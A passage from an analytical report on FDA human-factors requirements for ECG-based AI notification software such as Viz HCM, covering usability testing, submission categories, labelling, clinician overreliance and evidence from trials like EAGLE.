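The percentages are shares of the problems that the 60 people found between them. An error that 1% of users would make has about a 55% chance of not occurring among 60 people, so it could easily have been missed. Fifteen people are enough to find nearly all the problems that 60 people find, but not necessarily nearly all the problems that exist.

FDA acknowledges that the usual formulas for sample size rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as every user being equally likely to meet a given problem. It also says that a test needs more people when the problem is subtle or the users are highly skilled, and both are true of overreliance by cardiologists. Fifteen participants is a practical minimum. FDA allows for a higher number for particular kinds of device but has not set one for notification software.

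### From an error to its cause

After the test, the manufacturer traces each error or close call to its cause. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no error say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and runs the test again. It can't simply promise better instructions or more training, because FDA wants evidence that these changes work.

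In another hypothetical case, which is closer to HCM flags, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because earlier warnings were false. The suggested remedies are fewer false alarms, more emphasis in the manual and training. If cardiologists were dismissing HCM flags for this reason, an assessor could easily trace the cause but would have no simple fix, because a higher cut-off would reduce false flags but miss more patients.

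The assessor may also conclude that the test itself caused an error. FDA describes a participant who did not check an expiry date because it seemed unlikely that anyone would supply expired parts in a test. FDA accepts such explanations but treats a large number of them as a sign that the test was unrealistic. A cardiologist who cancelled the young woman's scan might explain, "I assumed the software in your test was working." An assessor should be slow to dismiss that answer as a product of the test, since the same assumption would be dangerous in a clinic.

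Some risk always remains, and the manufacturer has to show that it can't practicably reduce that risk further and that the device's benefits outweigh it. FDA would accept the risk from users skipping the disinfectant wipe on these grounds, because the instructions were already clear and the meter is useful. A manufacturer could make the same argument about a cardiologist who understands the warning and cancels the scan anyway. But the possible harm is far worse than an infected fingertip, so the manufacturer would need much stronger evidence that nothing else would help.

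### What the manufacturer sends to FDA

How much of this work is submitted to FDA depends on the agency's other human-factors guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*. The final version has three submission categories, and FDA set 1 August 2026 as its start date.

| Category | Typical case | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modified device with the same interface, users, uses, setting, training and labelling | A conclusion and a short summary |
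| 2 | A device with no critical tasks, or one whose critical tasks do not call for new test results | The above, a description of the users, setting and interface, known use problems, and the reasons for leaving out a validation test |
| 3 | A device whose critical tasks call for test results | The above (without reasons for omitting a test), the use-related risk analysis, a summary of earlier evaluations, and the validation test |

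The manufacturer finds its category by working through four decision points:

- **A:** Is this a change to an existing device? If not, go to C. A new product can also count as a change if it borrows the human-factors evidence for a similar interface that the company already sells.
- **B:** Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling? If not, the submission is in Category 1, as with a better detection algorithm behind an unchanged screen.
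- **C:** Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? If not, it is in Category 2.
- **D:** Given the history of similar interfaces, the complexity of this one and the strength of the existing safeguards, should FDA see test results? If so, it is in Category 3. Otherwise it is in Category 2.

FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of the July briefing, gives some examples. A larger reservoir for an implanted drug pump falls into Category 2 because the doctor programs the pump exactly as before. Replacing the pump's monochrome programming screen with a touchscreen puts it in Category 3. A new blood lancet has critical tasks but falls into Category 2 because it is simple and resembles lancets that people have used for years.

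The category determines only what FDA receives. When asked, Fiala agreed that a Category 1 device would be subject to the same standard of validation testing as a similar Category 3 device.

### Industry's objection to the critical-task test

The draft that FDA published in December 2022 did not yet include decision point D, and a single critical task was enough to put a new device in Category 3. Shapiro (2023), in a post on an FDA law blog titled *The New FDA Draft Human Factors Guidance*, objected with the example of a surgical mask, whose one critical task is fitting it correctly. A company that copied a mask already on the market in every detail would still have to submit a full user test, even though FDA had not asked the maker of the original for one.

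RAPS's *Human factors guidance* reports that two trade associations raised similar complaints. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that FDA was ignoring other factors that affect risk, and that it could address human-factors questions through inspections and reports of problems after sale. AdvaMed worried that even makers of devices without critical tasks would have to run validation tests.

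In response, FDA added decision point D, so a critical task no longer automatically leads to Category 3. A company that changes an existing device can also explain why it doesn't need a new test. Al-Faruque (2026) writes in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* that this explanation should include objective evidence that the existing safeguards still work.

Lenz (2026) points out in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* that companies and FDA can disagree about what counts as complex. In her experience, reviewers expect to see the results of human-factors studies, so she advises companies to have them ready even if they think they don't need to submit them. At the July briefing, FDA declined to define complexity and noted that artificial intelligence keeps changing what the word means.

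Shapiro's objection is convincing for masks but much less so for notification software, because the considerations at decision point D are poor guides to overreliance. A cardiologist can trust an app too much even if it is very simple, with one button and a yes-or-no result. A history without reported problems is also weak evidence. Someone may notice a badly fitting mask and complain, but if a cardiologist cancels a scan because no flag appeared, the patient may go undiagnosed for years, and nobody will connect the missed diagnosis with the app. The post-sale reports that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested relying on would miss most such cases.

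Makers of cardiology notification software have less room to argue because FDA's guidance leaves device-specific requirements in force, and the third special control requires an assessment whatever the submission category. But the control does not specify a validation test or a number of users. A later manufacturer might argue that a written analysis is enough because its app is so similar to Viz HCM. The phrase "assessment of the intended users" suggests that FDA expects evidence from real people, but it does not quite settle the question.

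### The Viz HCM usability test

Viz.ai ran its test before the new guidance existed. According to FDA, the company wrote a use-related risk analysis to identify the hazards and critical tasks, then had 16 clinical users work through two scenarios. Observers rated each task as correct use, a use error, a close call or a use difficulty.

There were no use errors. All 16 users understood the intended use and what the HCM flag meant, and all said they would not rely on the device to make a diagnosis. Fifteen of the 16 acknowledged the flag when reviewing the ECG record. The FDA concluded that the intended users could understand the product's labelling and use it properly in the expected setting.

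This is good evidence on the point in special control (3), because a flag that looked like a diagnosis would probably have confused at least one or two of the 16 users. It is weaker evidence about overreliance. The users' statements about diagnosis show what they understood and intended, but good intentions may not prevent overreliance, as with the breast-screening readers who distrusted their software.

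FDA does not describe the two scenarios. The results it reports concern the flag, and none involves a patient who was not flagged or was flagged wrongly. FDA's summary explains "device output" as "the HCM flag". A manufacturer who reads the special control in the same way can satisfy it without testing how clinicians interpret a missing flag.

FDA should say more about the one user who did not acknowledge the flag. This person may have seen the flag and not mentioned it, or may have been reading the ECG first and would have reached the flag later. If the user overlooked it, this resembles the first illustration in the risk analysis above, and it is hard to see why it was not a use error. A cardiologist who overlooked one flag in 16 would miss about nine of the 137 correct flags in every 100,000 ECGs.

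### What 16 users can show

A test without errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If a share *p* of all users would make a certain error, and the participants are a random sample who act independently, the chance that none of 16 makes it is

(1 − *p*)¹⁶

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance that none of 16 makes it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 17% | 5% |
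| 25% | 1% |

An error that one user in 20 would make is therefore almost as likely to stay hidden as to appear. The fourth row gives the usual upper limit, about 17%. If that were the true error rate, a test would have no errors only 5% of the time, so statisticians call it the one-sided 95% upper bound. A test with no errors is consistent with any rate from zero up to that limit. For the unacknowledged flag, one case in 16, the same method gives an upper bound of about 26%.

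Viz.ai would have needed 59 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that 5% of users make, and 299 for an error that 1% make. Running two scenarios with each person helps less than testing twice as many people, because someone who handles one flag carefully will probably handle the next one carefully too.

Human-factors specialists would reply that the calculation misses the purpose of the test, which is to find faults in the design. FDA describes validation testing as "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise" and sets no acceptable error rate. One participant who has difficulty and can explain why may be enough to reveal a fault. Bad design also tends to affect many people. If a button misled 30% of users, the chance that it would mislead none of the 16 participants is about one in 300.

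The reply is a good defence of using small tests to find faulty screens, but it gives weaker support for treating them as evidence that overreliance is rare. Overreliance depends at least as much on the patient, the workload and the cardiologist's past experience with the software as on the screen, so a test that finds nothing wrong with the interface can still leave the size of that risk almost unknown.

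Even so, 16 people could have revealed a good deal about false reassurance if they had faced the right case. If 15% of cardiologists would cancel the young woman's scan on learning that no flag had appeared, a test of 16 cardiologists using a scenario based on her records would have had a 93% chance of including at least one who would cancel. Some might have cancelled the scan even without the software, but the assessor could have asked about their reasons in the interview. The choice of scenarios therefore probably limited the Viz HCM test more than the number of users did.

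### Testing only cardiologists

The participants in the Viz HCM test were cardiologists. FDA noted that no other clinicians had taken part but considered the test "likely adequate" because doctors outside cardiology would probably be more inclined to refer a patient for follow-up, which is the device's purpose.

This argument is plausible when the software flags a patient. A family doctor who has no confidence in reading an ECG for signs of HCM has little reason to overrule the software and can pass the decision to a cardiologist. The downside is some unnecessary referrals and a longer wait for echocardiograms. FDA gives no data to support the prediction, but the prediction fits the finding that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow a computer's suggestions.

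The same deference becomes dangerous when no flag appears. A doctor who follows the software because it seems more reliable on HCM than their own judgment may be reassured by the missing flag. The family doctor has also seen few patients with the disease, and so has less experience to draw on when questioning the result.

Among 200 patients with HCM and symptoms, the software would flag 137 and miss 63 at its published sensitivity. If cardiologists follow up 95% of both groups, they miss seven flagged patients and three unflagged ones, ten in all. If family doctors refer every flagged patient, as FDA expects, but are reassured about 20% of the unflagged patients, they miss 13, all of them unflagged. The 95% and 20% figures are invented, but the example shows that doctors who respond perfectly to flags can still miss more disease than doctors who don't.

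FDA's own guidance suggests testing both cardiologists and family doctors. If family doctors are among the intended users and their knowledge could affect how they use the device, they form a separate group that needs at least 15 participants. If the app is meant only for cardiologists, the manufacturer doesn't need to test anyone else, but then FDA would hardly have needed to explain why other doctors were left out of the test. Testing 15 family doctors, with a case like the young woman's among their scenarios, would have been an easy way to check FDA's assumption.

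## What labels and screen design do to reliance

FDA's other measure against overreliance is labelling. Clinicians read a label before using the software, if they read it at all, and then make hundreds of decisions without it in view. Experiments suggest that a warning makes people more careful if they see it just before a task. But people who have been warned still make more mistakes with a faulty AI than people working without AI.

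### What the label must contain

The fourth special control in FDA's decision summary has seven items. Most are easy to match to particular errors, although the summary doesn't list the matches.

| What the label must include | Error it addresses |
|---|---|
| Test methods, patients, hardware and results, with figures for subgroups and the expected minimum performance | Giving an output more or less weight than its accuracy warrants |
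| Limitations, and groups for whom the device may not perform as expected | Trusting an output for a patient unlike those in the study |
| A warning not to rule out follow-up because the software suspected nothing | Cancelling a scan, or never ordering one, because no flag appeared |
| A statement that the output should not replace a full evaluation and may not be enough on its own to justify further testing | Treating a flag as a diagnosis, or acting on it without reading the records |
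| Warnings about recording conditions that may affect the result | Accepting an output from a poor recording |
| Guidance on interpreting the output and on the usual follow-up | Misreading a flag, or ordering the wrong test |
| The type of sensor data and the compatible sensors | Using recordings from an unsupported machine |

The most dangerous error is to skip follow-up because the device raised no flag. Viz HCM's labelling addresses this as a limitation: "The results of the device are not intended to rule-out HCM follow-up." This wording describes what the manufacturer intends and leaves the cardiologist to work out what to do. An instruction such as "Do not cancel a heart scan because no flag appeared" would be harder to misunderstand.

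Correct accuracy figures can still mislead. FDA lets manufacturers report negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged patients who don't have the disease. For Viz HCM, at a prevalence of one in 500, this would be 99.94%. That figure mostly reflects how rare HCM is, but a clinician could take it as a strong reason to skip a scan. The sensitivity of 68.4% is a much better guide to how little reassurance a missing flag offers, because it means the software misses nearly a third of patients with HCM.

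FDA doesn't define "expected minimum performance", so a manufacturer could report either the lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity, 62.8%, or the result from its weakest hospital, 57.5%. A cardiologist at a community hospital would learn more from the weakest hospital's result.

None of the seven items warns clinicians against dismissing flags. Guidance on interpretation could include such a warning, but the statement that a flag may not be enough could encourage clinicians to dismiss flags.

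### A prompt that may not be enough

FDA defines the class as software whose output is "the basis for further testing", but it also requires a statement that the output may not suffice as the sole basis for further testing. Both can be true if the cardiologist reads the patient's records before ordering a scan, as in the Viz HCM workflow, because the records might contain a reason not to scan, such as a recent echocardiogram.

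But a cautious cardiologist could take the statement to mean that a scan needs a second justification, such as fainting or an affected parent, which would defeat the purpose of the software. In the earlier example, doctors without the software ordered scans for 60 of the 200 people with HCM, while doctors who also followed up flags found 156. A doctor who waited for a second reason would scan none of the additional 96, because they had no symptoms or family history that would have led to a scan.

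Viz HCM's accuracy doesn't justify waiting either. Even where only one person in 500 has HCM, a flag alone raises the chance of disease far above the assumed 2% threshold.

The statement makes more sense for other devices in the class. Follow-up for pulmonary hypertension can include heart catheterization, and a doctor should want more than a flag before recommending it. FDA wrote the same requirement for every condition, whatever the follow-up involves. For HCM, a manufacturer could resolve the tension by explaining that clinicians should check the records for reasons not to scan, and that a lack of symptoms is not such a reason.

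### Why labelling ranks last

FDA takes its ranking of remedies from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The ranking puts safe design first, protective measures second and information last.

The order reflects how much each measure depends on the user. If a designer removes a button that people press by mistake, users don't have to remember to avoid it. A low-battery alert works only if someone responds, but it appears when the problem does. A sentence in a manual works only if the user has read it, remembers it and recognises that it applies to the patient at hand.

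FDA classes a warning in a manual as information, but it classes a warning screen that users see before they proceed as a protective measure, which ranks higher. A manufacturer could therefore strengthen the warning about missing flags by putting it on a screen in the app. But a cardiologist who cancels a scan in the hospital's booking system may never open the app.

A human-factors assessment protects patients mainly through the changes it leads to. If the assessors find nothing to change, clinicians encounter only one of FDA's two measures, the label. FDA notes that any single strategy may be only partly effective and that manufacturers may need several. It still wants the labelling to cover the hazard unless a design change makes the error impossible.

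There is little evidence on how many clinicians read the labelling of AI software. A hospital may buy an app centrally and switch it on for dozens of cardiologists, few of whom have any reason to open the manual. A validation test could provide some, because nobody tells the participants to open the manual and an observer could count how many do. FDA doesn't report this number for Viz HCM.

### Whether warnings change decisions

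Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings that people did read. Participants imagined they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined whether the patient was ill. A simulated AI labelled each of 60 pictures "positive" or "negative". It mislabelled ten, all with 40% dark and 60% light cells, so anyone who looked carefully could catch the errors.

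In the first experiment, 175 students read different descriptions of the AI before classifying 60 pictures with its help. They then classified more pictures without it.

| What the students read about accuracy | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on equally mixed pictures when the AI was right | Errors on the first kind of picture after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% | 7% |
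| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Nothing | 29% | 5% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute's data only weakly support their conclusion that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. The students who read about errors did significantly better than the uninformed students only in the second half of the assisted pictures, and they did not differ significantly from the students who read that the AI was 80% correct. Kim and Song, whose earlier experiments Vicente and Matute cite, found that information about performance made people less likely to accept an AI's advice, however it was phrased.

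The second experiment provides better evidence for warnings in general. Its 198 online participants read either that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes or only that AI systems can help reduce human error. When the AI was wrong, the warned participants made errors about 17% of the time and the others about 30%. Whether the AI's mistakes were false positives or false negatives made no significant difference.

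The third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that worked without the AI. The warning gave some protection, but participants who used the AI with the warning still made more errors than those who worked without it.

These results probably overstate how well labels work. The participants read a short warning minutes before a roughly 15-minute task, while a cardiologist may have read a manual months earlier. The participants were not clinicians, and they could check every recommendation by looking at the picture. A warning to look more closely is less useful to a cardiologist who can't confirm or exclude HCM without a scan.

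The experiments were also unlikely to show the main harm of a warning, which comes from people distrusting correct advice. That distrust did little damage in the experiments because participants could see the right answer for themselves, but when a cardiologist distrusts a correct flag, the patient may never have a scan.

For this reason, a label for notification software should not emphasise every kind of error. Warning cardiologists that six in seven Viz HCM flags are false could lead them to ignore flags, even though a flag makes HCM nearly 70 times as likely as it was before. The label should instead emphasise that the software misses about one in three patients with HCM, which would make a missing flag less reassuring.

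The participants also kept making errors after the AI was turned off. In the second experiment, those who had seen no warning made errors on about 28% of the pictures that the AI had misclassified, compared with about 14% for those who had seen one. Cardiologists might acquire the weaknesses of notification software in the same way. Viz HCM misses HCM in more women than men, so a cardiologist who sees its flags for years could come to suspect HCM less often in women, even when reading ECGs without it.

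Training gives manufacturers and hospitals more time to explain such weaknesses. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites a finding by Bernstein and colleagues that wrong results influence radiologists less if they have been trained to expect false positives and false negatives. But the physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training on AI, and those given flawed advice still did much worse than those given sound advice.

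Examples of failures may be more memorable than general cautions. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early were less inclined to follow it later, although a bad first impression can also put people off a useful system. A hospital could start training cardiologists with ECGs from HCM patients the software missed. It should also include patients without symptoms whom the software flagged correctly, so that cardiologists don't learn to distrust every notification.

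### Wording and negative results

"Suspected HCM" describes a flag better than "HCM" does, because most flags in a general population are false. It is less certain whether the extra word changes what cardiologists do. All 16 users in the Viz HCM test understood that the flag was not a diagnosis, but none of them saw a different wording. A proper experiment would give two groups of cardiologists the same records and flags, labeled "suspected HCM" for one group and "HCM" for the other. The most informative patients would be those like the man whose recent echocardiogram had already shown no sign of the disease.

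Manufacturers also choose whether to display negative results. They can do so in this class because FDA's database entry for coronary artery disease software describes an output on "the presence, absence, or likelihood" of the disease. Displaying a negative result would confirm that the software had received the ECG and provide a place for the warning about ruling out follow-up.

A "negative" label would also give the cardiologist something to rely on. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants sometimes accepted a wrong "negative" label even though they could see the evidence against it. The experiments didn't compare a negative label with no label, so they can't show which is safer for the young woman who fainted during exercise.

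A manufacturer could compromise by displaying only that the software has analysed the ECG and that it can't exclude HCM. Cardiologists would probably still read the lack of a flag as a negative result, but they would see the caveat at the same time, which is closer to the conditions in which warnings worked.

### Showing a probability

A yes-or-no output does not show how close a patient came to being flagged. If the young woman's ECG scored just below the cut-off, her cardiologist would want to know, because that score should be less reassuring than a very low one. A probability could provide this information, but only if it is accurate for the patients in question.

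Suppose Viz.ai displayed the chance of HCM calculated for the patients in its validation study, about 9% of whom had the disease. For an ECG that barely changed those odds, it might show "10%". If the patient came from a population where one in 500 people has HCM, the actual chance would be about 0.2%. A cardiologist who scans everyone above 2% would order the scan because of a number about 45 times too high.

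Even a well-calibrated number is easy to misread. A 1% risk can seem negligible even though it is five times the risk in the general population and half the assumed threshold for a scan. Low scores beside false marks may have similarly reassured the screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study. Displaying the usual risk and the threshold for follow-up alongside the number would help people interpret it.

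Leroy and colleagues plan to show how certain their autism software is about each suggestion, citing research in which this improved appropriate trust. They have good reason to try it, because participants' average confidence was 1.33 out of 2 with the software and 1.09 without it, although their decisions were no better. The difference in confidence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The new display might help, but only if the software is less certain when it is wrong.

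### Recording an opinion or a reason first

A system could make clinicians record their own opinion before it reveals its output. They could then compare the two and might notice when the output had changed their minds. The protection is limited, since the readers in Pesapane's experiment abandoned a correct answer about a third of the time after seeing a wrong recommendation.

This order can still bring large benefits when the software is right. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, reports that emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases when they used AI as a second reader. That result doesn't establish that AI is safer as a second reader than as a first.

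*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined the reverse order, with AI giving the first opinion and a human the second. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if AI had given that opinion as if a human had. The second readers may have been more willing to contradict software than a colleague, or the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. They also dismissed a few cancers the AI had correctly identified. Overall accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%) because the AI raised more false suspicions.

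For people having routine ECGs, recording an opinion first would take too long. Even ten extra seconds per ECG would add about 280 hours per 100,000 ECGs, and few of the opinions would be informative because nobody suspected HCM. Recording an opinion first would be much more practical for patients like the young woman. Her cardiologist had already booked a scan, so the system could retain that decision and prompt for a reason if anyone cancelled the scan.

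Writing a reason also takes time, and the total depends on when the system requires one. At 30 seconds per reason, explaining the response to every flag would take cardiologists about eight hours for every 100,000 ECGs. Explaining the lack of follow-up for every unflagged patient would take 825 hours, and most cardiologists would soon paste in the same sentence each time.

The rule could also bias decisions. Requiring a reason only for dismissed flags would make ordering a scan the easiest way to clear the screen, while requiring one for every scan would encourage cardiologists to dismiss flags. A fairer rule would require a one-line reason after every flag, whatever the decision, and again when someone cancels a scan that a doctor booked before the ECG.

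There is little direct evidence on requiring users of notification software to give reasons. Studies of decision support for ordering CT scans offer a rough comparison, but their results conflict. The pneumothorax paper cites a study at five centres in which a tool built into the health record cut CT use by 6–10% among doctors who ordered many scans but slightly increased it among those who ordered few. A randomised trial in Calgary found no significant effect. Doctors evidently differ in how they respond to a prompt, so an average could hide both overreliance and underreliance.

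Time already affects how specialists judge AI tools. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that looks for bleeding in the skull, neuroradiologists were more likely than other radiologists to agree that reviewing false positives took more time than the tool was worth. The difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the survey collected opinions but did not measure review time. Still, extra steps are likely to be least welcome where most flags are false.

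### Explanations and biased models

Many researchers hoped that clinicians would reject bad AI advice if they could see what it was based on. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised survey of hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. For each of nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, clinicians judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

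The researchers made some of the models systematically biased. One, for example, attended to low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The explanations highlighted this, so the clinicians in principle had enough information to dismiss the advice.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour called for better tools that clinicians can understand. A highlighted patch of an X-ray shows which area influenced a model's prediction, but the clinician still has to work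 out why that makes the prediction doubtful.

Later research offers little reassurance about explanations. ADIS, Leroy and colleagues' autism software, underlines its evidence in the child's record. Users' decisions were still correct only 40.0% of the time when ADIS was wrong, compared with 62.5% when it was right. Leroy and colleagues conclude that its wrong suggestions had the same kind of effect as wrong suggestions from software that gives no evidence. Their sample was small, but Vicente and Matute also cite a recent meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

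Explanations might help more with underreliance. Hildt suggests that the Copenhagen dispatchers may have neglected alerts about cardiac arrests partly because the software didn't explain them, so the dispatchers couldn't judge whether an alert was right. A cardiologist who has seen 20 false flags might take the next one more seriously if it pointed to an unusual pattern in the ECG. But explanations could also make false flags more persuasive.

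An explanation may also misdescribe how the software works. Hildt describes a study in which Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to classify brain scans by stage of dementia. They used LIME, a method that fits a simpler model around a single prediction, to identify the brain regions that influenced the predictions. The regions only partly overlapped between the networks, though all three were more than 82% accurate. The networks may have relied on different regions, but Hildt warns that LIME is an approximation and may not reflect how the networks work.

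In notification software, the greatest limitation of explanations is that an absent flag is hard to explain. An explanation of a flag can highlight part of the ECG, but if the software finds nothing, there is nothing to highlight. A note that the waves look normal could reassure the cardiologist even more than the missing flag alone.

### Testing whether users understand a label

In the validation test, any evaluation of the labelling comes after the tasks, so that it doesn't affect how participants work. To check the warning about missing flags, an assessor could then ask, "This patient's ECG produced no HCM notification. What does that tell you?" A satisfactory answer would include that the software can miss the disease and that the patient should still have any follow-up she otherwise needs. "She probably doesn't have HCM" may be true, but it leaves out both points.

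A participant can give this answer and still cancel the scan. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the students who had received no information about the AI's accuracy accepted more of its wrong advice than either of the other groups. Yet at the end they estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than the other groups' estimates. Knowing roughly how often the AI failed didn't tell them which recommendations to doubt.

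A cardiologist has the same problem with a warning that applies to every unflagged patient, nearly all of whom are healthy. The young woman is one of the few for whom the warning matters, and her cardiologist has to recognise this during a busy clinic.

The assessor should therefore give the cardiologists the young woman's records first, let them decide whether to keep her appointment, and only then ask what they think a missing flag means. That question is itself a reminder, and a reminder shortly before a task can change what people do. If the assessor asked it first, all 16 cardiologists might keep the appointment, and the assessor might wrongly credit the label.

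## What clinicians did after AI flags in practice

An AI flag can lead to a scan that nobody would otherwise have ordered for a patient with a disease, or to an unnecessary scan for a healthy person. A doctor may also take the lack of a flag as reassurance and skip a scan that a patient needs. Researchers often report the scans gained but not the scans lost. Two randomised trials of software that screens for weak heart pumping make it possible to count both. In each trial, doctors scanned about as many unflagged patients with the software as without it.

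### The EAGLE trial

Yao, Rushlow and colleagues reported the larger of these trials, called EAGLE, in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). Their software uses an ECG to estimate whether a patient has a low ejection fraction, defined in the trial as the heart pumping out no more than half the blood in its main chamber with each beat. FDA's cardiology class includes software for the same task.

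Medical Xpress' *AI algorithm aids early detection of low ejection fraction* (2021) describes a trial that randomly assigned 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals either to receive the algorithm's results (181 clinicians) or to give usual care (177 clinicians). Over eight months from August 2019, 22,641 adults without known heart failure had an ECG under these teams. A flag triggered an email suggesting an echocardiogram, followed by reminders if the clinician neither ordered one nor gave a reason for not doing so.

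The software analysed every ECG in both groups, so the researchers could compare flagged patients whose doctors knew about the flag with those whose doctors didn't. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts.

| | Clinicians received the results | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
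| Flagged patients | 692 | 664 |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 343 (49.6%) | 253 (38.1%) |
| Unflagged patients | 10,881 | 10,404 |
| Unflagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 1,879 (17.3%) | 1,764 (17.0%) |

Among flagged patients, 19.5% received a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction when their doctors had the AI results, compared with 14.5% under usual care. For every 1,000 flagged patients, the alerts led to about 115 more scans and 50 more diagnoses. The other 65 scans found normal pumping and are a fair measure of needless follow-up, although some may have revealed a different heart problem.

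The trade-off is less favourable if weak pumping is defined as an ejection fraction of 40% or less. By that definition, the additional scans led to about 28 more diagnoses, and the other 86 did not lead to one. This calculation assumes 56 such diagnoses among flagged patients under usual care. Thao and colleagues' table gives 70, but that figure does not match the percentage beside it and appears to include unflagged patients.

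EAGLE's flags were also right more often than a recent meta-analysis suggests. About 39% of the flagged patients who had a scan had a low ejection fraction. The meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), reports about 19.5% for this group, but that is the percentage among all flagged patients, whether or not they had a scan.

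### Scans for patients without a flag

EAGLE's doctors scanned slightly more of their unflagged patients than the doctors giving usual care did (17.3% against 17.0%), whereas they should have scanned fewer if a missing flag had reassured them. Allowing for chance, the true difference could range from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.3. The estimate is less certain than this range suggests because patients of the same team tend to receive similar care. With the correction that Ahmed and colleagues used for this trial, the possible fall grows to about 1.1 points, or one scan in 15. A large loss of scans is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

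Doctors with the software also found more unflagged patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less, 24 compared with 14. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign in it that these doctors stopped ordering needed scans.

This is the most reassuring evidence on omission errors from live care, but it has little bearing on patients like the young woman who fainted. The trial covered people with no symptoms or findings that suggested heart failure, so doctors would have booked few of the scans because they suspected weak pumping. Many of the 1,879 scans probably had other purposes. A doctor who orders an echocardiogram to investigate a heart murmur has no reason to cancel it because the software found no sign of weak pumping.

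Doctors may also have paid little attention to the absence of a flag. Only positive results triggered an email. Negative results were in the patient's record, but doctors rarely opened the software's report there. On average, each clinician with access to the results had about four flagged patients and 60 unflagged ones during the trial, which is little experience on which to build trust. In *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, a 2026 interview study, one physician said of AI readings that "if it says normal, it would probably be normal". A doctor with that attitude might respond differently to a displayed negative result than to the absence of an email.

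### Alerts on hospital wards in Taiwan

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, studied 13,631 inpatients at a Taipei hospital. None of their attending doctors was a cardiologist. The software flagged 629 patients in the group whose doctors received alerts and 583 in the other group.

Doctors who received alerts found a low ejection fraction in 79 flagged patients, compared with 50 for doctors without alerts. They also scanned fewer of their flagged patients, 231 (37%) versus 248 (43%). Scans found normal pumping in 24% of flagged patients in the alert group and 34% in the other group, so the alerts seem to have increased correct follow-up and reduced needless follow-up in this hospital.

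One explanation is that doctors with alerts asked a cardiologist to see more of their flagged patients (29% compared with 23.5%). The entire drop in scans was among patients whom no cardiologist saw, of whom 30% had a scan in the alert group and 40% in the other group. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerts made doctors more selective, but if doctors sent their most worrying patients to a cardiologist, the remaining patients would have needed fewer scans anyway. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, and their main analysis found no significant difference in scanning.

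Among unflagged patients, 14.5% had a scan in the alert group and 14.4% in the control group, again with no sign that alerts reduced scanning. This result is weaker than EAGLE's because Tsai and colleagues randomised patients, not doctors, so the same doctor could receive alerts for some patients and not for others. Doctors received no alert for control patients with suspicious ECGs, just as they received none for patients whose ECGs the software rated as normal. If doctors came to trust the absence of an alert, they might have ordered fewer scans in both groups, and comparing the groups would not have revealed it. EAGLE largely avoided this problem by randomising whole care teams.

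Tsai and colleagues also changed the trial after registering it. They had planned to count patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less over 90 days, but changed this to 50% or less over 30 days. They also reduced the planned sample, which was originally 84,000. They updated the public registry in October 2024, more than a year after the study period ended.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier Taiwanese trial of software that uses an ECG to predict whether a hospital patient is at high risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% of the others had died. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The benefit was mainly among flagged patients, who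 also received more intensive care when their doctors had the alerts.

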